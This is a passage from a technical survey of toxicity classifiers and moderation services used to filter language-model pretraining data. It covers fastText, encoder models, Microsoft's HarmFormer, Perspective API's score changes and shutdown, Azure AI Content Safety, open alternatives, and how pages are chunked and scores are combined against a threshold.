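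*Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most detailed account of using fastText to filter toxic web text. The corpus's builders trained two classifiers on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The "hate" classifier's positive examples were comments with any of the six toxicity labels, except those labelled only "obscene". The "NSFW" ("not safe for work") classifier's positive examples were all the comments labelled "obscene". Despite its name, the NSFW classifier therefore flags obscene abuse rather than sexual content in general.

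The team scored single sentences instead of whole pages. This suits fastText, which averages the vectors of the words in its input, so one slur makes up a tenth of the average in a ten-word sentence but only a thousandth in a thousand-word page. Sentences are also closer in length to the comments used for training.

### BERT-type and long-input classifiers

BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, models that turn text into vectors but don't generate text. Their main operation, attention, recalculates each token's vector using the tokens around it, so "idiot" can get a different vector after "you are an" than after "he never called you an". These models have already learned a good deal about language from unlabelled text, and a toxicity classifier needs only a small extra layer to turn their output into a score.

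The builder can train the encoder along with this layer, which is called fine-tuning, or freeze the encoder and train the layer alone. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for one epoch on 320,000 of Jigsaw's comments. *Apertus* and the Hindi corpus GigaLekh used frozen encoders. Freezing saves computing time in training and lets several classifiers use the same vectors, but the encoder cannot adapt to slurs or slang it represents badly.

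Most of these encoders read at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) scored only the first 512 tokens of each document and assumed that they represented the rest. This assumption is more reasonable for quality, the paper's filtering target, than for toxicity, because an abusive comment thread often follows an inoffensive article.

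Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text four times as long needs sixteen times as many comparisons. In *Longformer*, Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) had most tokens attend only to their neighbours and a few selected tokens attend to the whole text, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to length. Longformer can process 4,096 tokens at once, according to *NextLevelBERT* (2024). ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), alternates between local and full attention. It can process 8,192 tokens and is twice as fast as a comparable DeBERTa model on short texts. Longer documents still have to be truncated or split into chunks.

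| | fastText | BERT-type encoder | Long-input encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read at once | Any length, averaged | Usually 512 tokens | 4,096 to 8,192 tokens |
| Word order | Only within short runs | Across the whole input | Across the whole input, partly through neighbouring tokens |
| Usual hardware | Ordinary processors | GPUs | GPUs |
| Example of cost | 1,000 hours on 80 processors for 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 GPU hours for 15 trillion tokens | 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model, after a block list |

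The first two costs are for quality filters and come from *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), but the cost of running a classifier does not depend on what its labels mean. The third comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text related to biological weapons. A block list let about 92% of documents through without further checks, and ModernBERT classified only the rest. This works well when dangerous documents nearly always contain technical terms. It is riskier for toxicity, because hateful text that avoids the listed words would never reach the classifier.

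All three are far cheaper than prompting a large language model for every page. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of classifying a million film reviews at $12 to $33 with a fine-tuned encoder and $843 to $2,120 with GPT-4o or Claude. At those rates, classifying C4's 365 million documents would cost $4,500 to $12,000 with an encoder and $308,000 to $774,000 with a prompted model. The real figures would be higher because the average C4 document is somewhat longer than these reviews. Celadon, a small DeBERTa model, detected toxicity about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and was 40 times faster, taking 5 minutes per 100,000 samples instead of 3.4 hours.

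### Microsoft's study: five harms and three labels

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft built a harm classifier for English web pages. They defined harm, had experts label pages by that definition, and wrote a prompt that made GPT-4o apply it. They then trained HarmFormer, a classifier that takes long inputs, on GPT-4o's labels.

The definition covers five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. A page gets one of three labels in each category: safe, topical or toxic. Under hate and violence, an encyclopaedia article about riots is topical, while a page that promotes ethnic hatred is toxic. Under illegal activities, a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. "Toxic" here covers much more than the rudeness in Jigsaw's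 definition. Ideological harm, for example, includes health disinformation and conspiracy theories, which can be politely worded.

To find pages for the experts, the team ran a deliberately broad GPT-4o prompt over a million random Common Crawl pages and picked out about 50,000 that might involve one of the harms. From these, the team chose pages across all the topics, then added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two in-house specialists, each with more than five years' experience, labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, which is high for this kind of judgement.

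The labelling prompt contains guidelines and worked examples, and it asks GPT-4o to reason before answering. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4o detected toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, for an F1 of 0.83. Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, for an F1 of 0.63, so its flags were nearly as reliable as GPT-4o's, but it missed about half of the toxic pages. Much of this gap comes from the definition of toxicity, which covers fraud guides and vaccine myths that Jigsaw never trained Perspective to find.

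The comparison also favours GPT-4o in two ways. The team repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on the labelled pages, although they also mention a held-out development set. And since GPT-4o chose the candidate pages, any kind of toxic page it consistently fails to recognise is probably missing from the test. The team checked the broad prompt on about 200 relevant pages found through search engines, and it caught all of them, but searches for harmful topics are likely to return the obvious pages.

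The prompt worked much worse with other models. Gemini 2 Flash reached an F1 of 0.64, Gemma 2 27B reached 0.35, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the toxic pages. Anyone who reuses a published prompt with a different model has to test it again.

### How much toxic text the study found

The team then had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. A page can be toxic in more than one way, so the counts for the five harms add up to slightly more than the total.

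| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic for any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Illegal | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Ideological | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4's word list and FineWeb's block list of adult sites seem to have removed much of the sexual material, but both cleaned corpora have at least as large a share of hateful and ideologically harmful pages as the raw crawl. FineWeb also has the most self-inflicted harm, a category made up mostly of extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. This is probably because quality rules remove shopping pages and leave proportionally more writing about health, news and society. That would also explain why topical text is so common in FineWeb. A filter that could not separate topical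 from toxic text might remove more than a tenth of FineWeb.

These shares are estimates by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless pages, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of Common Crawl's toxic share and nearly half of C4's. The shares also depend on how toxicity is defined. Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more.

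The team built a benchmark called HAVOC, in which six language models continued 10,376 snippets from the same pages. GPT-4o judged 26.7% of the results toxic. The figure was 76% when the snippet was already toxic, but in those cases GPT-4o judged the snippet and continuation together, so a harmless continuation could still count as toxic. When the snippet was safe or topical, about 12% of the results were toxic. The team did not train a language model on filtered data, so these results don't measure the effect of filtering.

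### HarmFormer and its test

To train HarmFormer, the team selected pages from the 3 million and dropped most of the safe ones. They give the total as 258,000, but report about 253,000 for training and 14,000 each for development and testing, which adds up to 281,000. The model is a Longformer with 149 million parameters that reads the first 1,024 tokens of a page. It has five outputs, one per harm, and each classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic.

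Training on labels that matched the task improved F1 far more than changing the encoder or lengthening its input. HateBERT, an encoder adapted to abusive language, had an F1 of 0.39 before fine-tuning on the new labels and 0.81 afterwards. XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.82, and Longformer reached 0.83 when limited to the same 512 tokens. Doubling Longformer's input to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 to 0.85.

| Harm | Toxic pages among the experts' 491 | GPT-4o prompt's F1 against the experts | HarmFormer's F1 against the GPT-4o prompt |
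|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological | 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | 41 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal | 21 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted | 12 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Toxic for any harm | | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer is weaker on hate and violence than its overall score suggests, finding only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labeled toxic in those categories. The overall score is higher partly because sexual pages are easier to detect and were the largest toxic group in the raw crawl, and partly because it counts a toxic page as correct even if HarmFormer assigns it to the wrong harm. Many of the false positives were pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent act. GPT-4o also confused these with toxic pages, so the training labels were unreliable where topical and toxic pages are hardest to tell apart.

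HarmFormer's test labels came from the same prompt as its training labels, so its F1 of 0.85 measures only agreement with the judge, as do the F1 figures for the Portuguese and Hindi classifiers. The prompt's own F1 of 0.83 measures agreement with people, so HarmFormer's higher score doesn't show that it improves on the prompt. On hate and violence, the prompt found 61% of the pages that the experts called toxic. If HarmFormer finds 44% of what the prompt finds, it may find little more than a quarter of the experts' toxic pages. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of pages and HarmFormer could find some toxic pages that the prompt missed.

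Yue and Vance found an error that this kind of test would hide. They compared labels from seven language models with crowd ratings of news comments, and all seven models wrongly treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Claude labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". GPT-4o was not among the seven models, so its labels may or may not have this flaw.

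Mendu and colleagues could have checked for such errors by running HarmFormer on the 491 expert-labelled pages, but they report no such result. The only human-labelled data they tested it on was a set of 1,680 texts that OpenAI had published for evaluating moderation tools, 31% of them toxic. HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the GPT-4o prompt and 0.66 for Perspective. Perspective had higher precision than HarmFormer (0.82 against 0.64), but it flagged only 55% of the toxic texts, while HarmFormer flagged 84%. Most of the texts are far shorter than a web page, so the test is weak evidence of how HarmFormer handles the long documents it was built for.

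## Using a hosted service: Perspective API and Azure AI Content Safety

Developers who use a hosted service instead of training a classifier let the company that runs it decide what counts as harmful, how much text it will score per second, when the model changes and when the service ends. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw, closes on 31 December 2026. It still matters because developers have filtered corpora with it and more than 200 research papers use or study it. Azure AI Content Safety remains available, but it returns a different kind of score, and there is little public evidence of how well it works on web pages.

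### What Perspective returns

A request to Perspective contains a short text and the attributes to score. The six main attributes are toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each. A higher score means the model is more confident that the attribute is present, but a toxicity score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the texts with that score in a real corpus are toxic. Most researchers keep only the toxicity score.

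Perspective can return one score for the whole text and others for passages within it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) found that *RealToxicityPrompts* used the whole-text score, while HELM, a widely used benchmark for language models, used the score of the first passage. Two papers that report "Perspective toxicity" can therefore be measuring different stretches of text. The service also ignores everything after the first 501 characters, which makes it a poor fit for web pages.

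Perspective covers 18 languages and has always been free, although users had to apply for access. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

### A model that reads bytes

Many language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A disguised insult such as "1d10t" breaks into pieces that the model has rarely seen together, and a vocabulary built for one language works poorly for others. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that instead reads bytes, the numbers that computers use to store characters. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three.

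The model first looks up a vector for each byte. At every position, it takes blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, condenses each block into a single vector and scores it. It turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the four vectors. Training adjusts this scoring, so the model learns which groups of bytes are useful instead of relying on a list. The model then averages neighbouring positions to halve the sequence length, which saves computing time, and passes the result to a standard attention-based network. A final layer produces the output scores.

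Jigsaw first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, about 20 bytes long on average, in web pages and in 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then trained the model to predict toxicity from 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Some of the comments used in the first step came from Perspective's own users, whose text Jigsaw could keep unless they set the "doNotStore" option. A builder with an unpublished corpus would have had good reason to set it.

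Lees and colleagues measured the results with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The larger of their two models averaged 0.919 over twelve languages, compared with 0.840 for a BERT-type model that Jigsaw had trained on the same kind of comments. The BERT-type model was slightly better in English, at 0.982 against 0.977. The new model had a clearer advantage on comments that mixed languages, scoring 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the BERT-type model and 0.72 for the existing Perspective service. On covert toxicity, such as subtly demeaning remarks, it reached only 0.607 even after extra training for that task. The main test used comments from Perspective's own traffic, so these figures apply to comment moderation, not to filtering web pages.

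Jigsaw deployed the larger model in December 2021, but only for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. English and the other existing languages stayed on their older models, and the team planned to move them later. A "Perspective score" can therefore come from different models, depending on the language and the date.

### How many developers filtered with it

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their 2026 review by how each used Perspective. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 61 used it to evaluate the output of language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in studies of online discussion, and 18 examined Perspective itself. The remaining 29, including work by Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, used it to filter training data.

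The figure of 29 probably overstates how many teams filtered a pretraining corpus. The review's category also covers data for aligning models, and it lists the datasets ToxicChat and AustroTox under filtering, though both are labelled collections for studying toxic language. One researcher assigned the categories by hand, and a language model's check matched 80% of them. But companies often don't publish how they filter their data, so some uses would not appear in any paper.

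*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that Google's PaLM 2 team used a fixed version of Perspective to label part of its training data by toxicity. Google could freeze a version for its own use, but outside users could not request an old one. The paper also cites Gopher, an earlier large model, whose data DeepMind filtered with Google SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography.

### Scores that changed without notice

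Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by using Perspective to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that Gehman and colleagues had scored with it in 2020. Each sentence is split into a prompt, which a language model is asked to continue, and the original continuation.

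The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The change was larger for high scores. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale, but after rescoring, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter (0.75 to 1). A filter with a threshold of 0.75 would have removed almost five times as many of these sentences in 2020 as in 2023.

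Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a phrase about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several phrases with misspelled or compound swear words rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 or more. Perspective had apparently become better at distinguishing abuse from unfamiliar names, which is good for a new filter but makes old and new scores hard to compare.

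The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary web text. High scores are rare on the web, so a sample with 25,000 sentences in the top quarter of the score range contains unusually many that the 2020 model scored too high. Those scores would tend to fall under almost any new model.

Updates also affected much newer results. HELM was about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its data in April 2023, yet the measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of its 37 language models, and 24 of the 37 changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its output was the same.

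An update during a long filtering run would be worse, because the same threshold would remove different kinds of text before and after the update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. Anyone filtering data with a hosted service could rescore a control set every day and stop the run if the scores change.

### The closure and the archive

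Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for access and for higher limits in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reason for the shutdown is that AI has advanced and fewer people now need a separate tool for this job. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave to raters. Without them, nobody can examine how the service reached its scores.

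To preserve some of Perspective's output, they also sent 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and published 5.9 million sets of scores. Each record has the six attribute scores, the time of the request and an identifier, but not the text, which users have to get from the original dataset. Perspective returned scores for 96% of the records. Most of the failures were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish.

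A builder can run a new classifier on the texts in the archive and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive can't be used to score new web pages, and because its scores come from a single summer, it doesn't show what earlier versions of Perspective would have given. About a third of it is Civil Comments, and much of the rest is tweets, other comments and test prompts for language models. Someone could train a copy of Perspective on these scores, but the copy would also reproduce Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for comparison with older work, and using human labels to judge new tools.

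### Azure's four categories

Azure AI Content Safety rates each text separately for the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, as Microsoft's *Harm categories* explains. The hate category covers attacks on people or groups because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, as well as harassment and bullying. The service has no general category for rudeness, so swearing that is neither sexual nor aimed at anyone may get a severity of 0. To remove everything that Jigsaw would call toxic, a builder would have to add a word list or another classifier.

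Severity is a whole number from 0 to 7. Users can also ask for a shorter scale, which lowers each odd number by one, leaving 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft calls these levels safe, low, medium and high. The table gives examples of each level from Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, which uses the same four categories.

| Level | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm |
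|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (0–1) | Education, history, statistics | Medicine, mentions of romantic relationships | News, history, technical details of hunting guns | Medical text, first-aid tips |
| Low (2–3) | Stereotypes, slurs quoted in research or dictionaries | Sex scenes in fiction that are not very graphic | Violence in fiction, personal experience of violence | Personal accounts, including requests for help |
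| Medium (4–5) | Bullying, dehumanising language, Holocaust denial | Explicit descriptions of arousal, advertisements for sex toys | Threats, instructions for violence, accounts of genocide that don't endorse it | Mockery of victims, encouragement to self-harm |
| High (6–7) | Calls for violence against a group, praise of genocide | Detailed sexual acts, abuse, any sexual reference to minors | Terrorist propaganda, planning of attacks | Suicide instructions, praise of suicide |

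Some of these descriptions overlap. Microsoft lists history as "safe" under violence, but it lists historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as "medium", even when the writer condemns them. Mentions of well-known mass shootings are also "medium". A sober history of the Holocaust could therefore get the same severity as advice on how to kill a stranger, which is one of Microsoft's examples of medium violence. Microsoft uses medium as the default threshold when it filters text for language models on its platform. A builder who copied that default could lose topical text that a good pretraining filter should keep.

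The full scale has similar problems. Microsoft describes hate level 2 as text that portrays identity groups positively or defends them, but gives the example "I hate you." Level 1 is for text that mentions groups without bias. If these descriptions are taken literally, an article defending refugees would score higher than a neutral one, and a threshold of 2 would remove it. The only way to learn how the model scores such articles is to test it on them.

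### Why whole numbers make thresholds harder

Perspective's scores fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so a builder can rank the documents and cut the ranking at any point. Azure's full scale offers only seven useful thresholds per category, and its short scale offers three. Suppose 9% of the pages in a corpus have a violence severity of 3 or more and 3% have 4 or more. A builder can't remove just the worst 5% with this score alone, because all level-3 pages get the same score.

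Microsoft defines severity by how serious the consequences of showing the text would be, and the service does not report the model's confidence. Raising the threshold in Azure therefore limits filtering to the texts rated most extreme, whereas in Perspective it usually limits filtering to those the model flags most confidently. If Azure wrongly rates a crime novel as a level-6 threat, a higher threshold won't keep the novel in the dataset, but it will let through thousands of milder insults that the model had identified correctly.

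The builder can partly remedy this by setting a different threshold for each category, perhaps high for violence, to protect history and news, and medium for sexual content. The builder can also have people label a sample of pages at each level to estimate what share is really harmful. If 90% of level-5 pages turn out to be harmful but only 40% of level-4 pages, the builder can estimate how many harmless pages each threshold would remove and how many harmful ones it would keep, but still can't remove only the worse half of level 4.

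Microsoft's Foundry documentation is confusing because it labels the "low" threshold the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive, but describes the reverse behaviour. The low setting flags everything from low severity upwards, while the high setting flags only the most severe text.

### Limits that Microsoft states

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* confirms the limit of 10,000 characters per request, but the older *Transparency Note* gives 1,000 and adds that shorter texts get more accurate results. Microsoft seems to have raised the limit since, but longer texts may still be harder to classify accurately, so a builder should compare results on long and short chunks before filling every request to the maximum.

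Microsoft has trained and tested the text models in eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It expects them to work in many others, with varying quality, and tells customers to do their own testing. Users can define their own categories, but these work only in English and are limited to 1,000 characters per request and five requests per second, so they are of little use for a large corpus.

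The *Transparency Note* also warns that the service may struggle with large volumes of text, fail to take context into account and be slow to recognise new kinds of harmful language. Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure because results depend on the customer's data. It suggests starting with about 50 examples per category, then measuring false positives and false negatives. It also recommends using the service to support human reviewers instead of replacing them. This is practical for a website with a few hundred disputed comments a day, but not for training data with hundreds of millions of flagged pages.

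Microsoft also retires old versions of the API, withdrawing the previous version 90 days after it releases a compatible new stable one. This policy does not cover changes to the model behind the API, so the control set that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend is useful here too.

### Little evidence on web text

No public account of a pretraining corpus seems to name Azure AI Content Safety as its filter. Even Microsoft researchers, Mendu and colleagues, wrote a GPT-4o prompt and trained HarmFormer to classify web pages. *Safety Pretraining* used its own classifier and an open language model. Some developers may use Azure without saying so, since reports such as the *Beam Model Technical Report* do not always name the filtering tool.

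Independent tests of accuracy are also scarce. *Aetheria* (2025) compares several tools on AIR-Bench. On the benchmark's text-only examples, Azure was usually right when it flagged something (precision 0.85) but missed most of the harmful examples (recall 0.40), for an F1 of 0.55. OpenAI's moderation service was similar, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.46. The paper proposes a competing system, which scored highest with an F1 of 0.92. The benchmark's definition of harm and the chosen severity threshold could both have affected Azure's recall. If the benchmark includes fraud, for instance, Azure would miss it because none of its four categories covers fraud.

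In a larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services. The Microsoft product they tested was the older Azure Content Moderator, so the audit is weaker evidence about the current service than its size suggests. In its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, Microsoft says that the older tool gives yes-or-no classifications and that its classifiers support only English, and it advises customers to switch to the newer service.

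### Scoring a billion pages

A hosted service may be too slow even when its scores are good enough. Suppose a builder splits each of a billion pages into six chunks. At 1,000 requests a second, the six billion requests would take about 69 days, and the standard limits are much lower than 1,000 a second. The table uses the limits that *Lost in Moderation* gives for Perspective and OpenAI, and Microsoft's current limit for Azure.

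| Service | Requests per second | Time for six billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1 | 190 years |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 25 | 7.6 years |
| Azure AI Content Safety, paid tier | 100 | 1.9 years |
| Rate assumed in the example | 1,000 | 69 days |

Customers can ask Microsoft for a faster rate, and Jigsaw used to raise limits on request. Even so, six billion requests is a very large job by the standards of comment moderation, equal to 12 days of Perspective's entire traffic at its peak.

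An Azure user could save time by sending whole pages instead of 1,000-character chunks. A 6,000-character page fits into one request instead of six, and a billion requests at 100 a second take 116 days. The bill would still be about $2.3 million, because Microsoft charges by the amount of text, not by the request. The user would also get one set of severity scores per page instead of six, and so could not tell which part of the page caused a high score.

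The delay comes mainly from the companies' limits, not computation. In a load test, Lees and colleagues ran the smaller version of their Perspective model at 1,000 queries a second on a single TPU v2, an older Google chip for running neural networks. At that rate, ten chips running a private copy of such a model could score the six billion chunks in a week, if the chunks were about as short as the test queries. Jigsaw has not offered outside users a copy, but similar classifiers can be downloaded.

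### What can replace Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues consider four alternatives. Detoxify is a set of open classifiers released in 2020 by the company Unitary. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a hosted service. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guardrail models that anyone can download.

| | Detoxify | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Llama Guard and ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | The builder keeps a copy of the model | OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" | The builder keeps a copy of the model and must also save the prompt |
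| Definition of harm | Jigsaw's, learned from its competition data | Thirteen fixed categories | Written into the prompt |
| Languages | 7 | Needs testing in each language | Needs testing in each language |
| Cost | The builder's own computing | Free, with a limited rate | The builder's own computing, and more of it |

Detoxify is the closest substitute, since it was trained on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. A builder who wants to imitate an old Perspective filter could use the archive to find the Detoxify threshold that flags roughly the same texts. Civil Comments would be a poor choice for this because Detoxify was trained on it.

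OpenAI's endpoint is free, but it is risky for research for the same reason Perspective was. OpenAI controls the categories and the model, and may change or withdraw either. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise new projects to use downloadable models with clear version numbers.

With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the builder can write the definition, including an exception for topical text. Hartmann and colleagues object that people usually track prompts no better than companies tracked models, and they conclude that no existing classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. That seems too pessimistic for a single filtering project, because others can repeat the work if the team publishes the exact model, prompt and threshold. The team still has to show that the prompt does what the team intends.

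Guardrail models are built for chat messages, not web pages. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpGuard* that general-purpose guardrail models also lack specialist knowledge. For example, a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk.

These models need far more computing than Detoxify. At the speeds Celadon's builders measured, classifying six billion chunks would take about 204,000 hours with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 5,000 with Celadon, their small classifier. A guardrail model of Llama's size could be faster if it answers with a single word, but would probably still be too slow to run on every page.

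No tool is clearly the most accurate in the available tests. On the text in AIR-Bench, *Aetheria* reports an F1 of 0.90 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, well above the two hosted services. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Mendu and colleagues found that Llama Guard and Perspective had the same F1. Llama Guard found 81% of the toxic texts, but its precision was only 0.56. Perspective was more precise but missed nearly half of the toxic texts.

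That difference would grow on web text, where toxic pages are much rarer. The published figures imply that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 29% of the harmless texts in the test and Perspective about 5%. With the same error rates on 1,000 pages, 40 of them toxic, Llama Guard would flag 32 toxic and 275 harmless pages, and Perspective would flag 22 toxic and 52 harmless. Both would likely do better in practice, because ordinary web pages are probably easier to recognise as harmless than texts chosen to test a moderation tool. Adding examples to Llama Guard's prompt raised its precision to 0.64 but lowered its recall slightly, to 0.78.

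## Scoring whole documents and choosing a threshold

Most toxicity classifiers and services score short texts, but filtering web data requires a decision about each whole page. Developers need a rule for splitting pages and combining the scores of the pieces, and a threshold that suits a corpus in which toxic pages are rare.

### Why tools made for comments fail on long pages

Some tools process only the start of a page. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Talas and Hutchings, note that Perspective's documentation left out its 501-character limit. Talas and Hutchings found the limit when they scored song lyrics from a hacking forum. If they put the same 501 harmless characters in front of each set of lyrics, every text got the same score. An average C4 document has about 2,000 characters, so Perspective would have scored roughly the first quarter of it.

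Harmless text can also dilute a document's score when the document is well short of such a limit. One set of abusive lyrics scored 0.63 on its own and 0.18 with a few lines of the poster's opinion above it. fastText averages word vectors, which dilutes the scores of long pages in the same way.

A web page may also contain several people's words. A comment usually expresses its author's own view, whereas a news report can quote a threat, explain who made it and condemn it three paragraphs later. Training on comments therefore provides few examples of harmful language that is quoted and put in context. Mendu and colleagues say they built HarmFormer partly because existing tools focus on single sentences.

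### Sentences, chunks and whole documents

Splitting a page avoids the length limit and reduces dilution, but the pieces lose context. A sentence that quotes a slur, scored alone, gets the same score whether the next sentence endorses the slur or condemns it. Larger pieces keep more context but increase dilution.

The builder also has to combine the chunk scores into one score for the page, usually by taking the highest or the average. Suppose a page has 20 chunks, of which one scores 0.95 and the others score 0.02 each. Almost any threshold would flag the page if applied to the highest score, 0.95, but pass it if applied to the average, which is about 0.07.

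An average works better for properties that run through a whole page, such as its subject. *DETER* (2026), which describes a way to keep a model from learning chosen subjects, uses an average to find medical documents. Its classifier splits a document into chunks that fill the encoder's input, turns each chunk into a vector and scales the vectors to the same length, so that each chunk counts equally. It then averages the vectors and classifies the result. An article about heart surgery is usually medical from beginning to end, so averaging loses little, but it can hide a single vicious comment under an otherwise harmless article.

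For toxicity, researchers often take the highest chunk score. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on their expert-labelled pages, they cut each page into 500-character chunks, used the highest chunk score and chose a threshold of 0.4 on a development set. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which measured toxicity in peer-review comments, also used the highest chunk score, but its chunks overlapped. Each was 510 tokens long and shared 254 tokens with the next, so an insult cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. With this overlap, a 5,000-token page needs 19 chunks instead of 10.

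The strictest version of this rule flags a document if any single sentence is toxic. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of several text corpora, applied it using a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. This flagged 5.75% of C4's documents, while matching words from a list flagged only 0.01%. The paper suggests that the classifier may have caught subtleties that C4's own word list had missed, but false positives could explain the figure just as well. An average C4 document has about 430 tokens, or roughly 20 sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless sentences at random, it would flag 5.8% of such documents even if C4 contained no toxic text.

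| Source | Piece scored | Rule for the document |
|---|---|---|
| *What's In My Big Data?* | Sentence | Toxic if any sentence is toxic |
| Mendu and colleagues, testing Perspective | 500 characters | Highest score |
| *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* | 510 tokens, overlapping | Highest score |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Up to 8,192 tokens | Flagged if any chunk passes the threshold |
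| *DETER* | Chunks that fill the encoder's input | One score for the average of the chunk vectors |

The builder can delete pieces smaller than a document, whatever size of text the classifier scores. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which targeted medical text, found that only half of the tokens in documents flagged as medical were medical, which is the argument for filtering single tokens.

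### The price of taking the highest score

Every extra chunk gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless page of n chunks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, a page of five chunks has a 2.5% chance of a false flag, a page of 20 has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995^20), and a document of 100 has a 39% chance. A rule that scores a document by its highest-scoring chunk therefore removes long documents much more often than equally harmless short ones. C4's word list had the same bias.

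Errors tend to cluster within pages. A page on breast cancer repeats the same words throughout, so a classifier that misjudges one chunk will probably misjudge others. For a given error rate per chunk, this clustering lowers the share of pages affected. If the chunks on each page were either all misjudged or all judged correctly, the share would be 0.5%, so the true figure for 20-chunk pages should lie somewhere between 0.5% and the 9.5% expected from independent errors. Clustering is still a problem, because it concentrates the errors on particular subjects and ways of writing.

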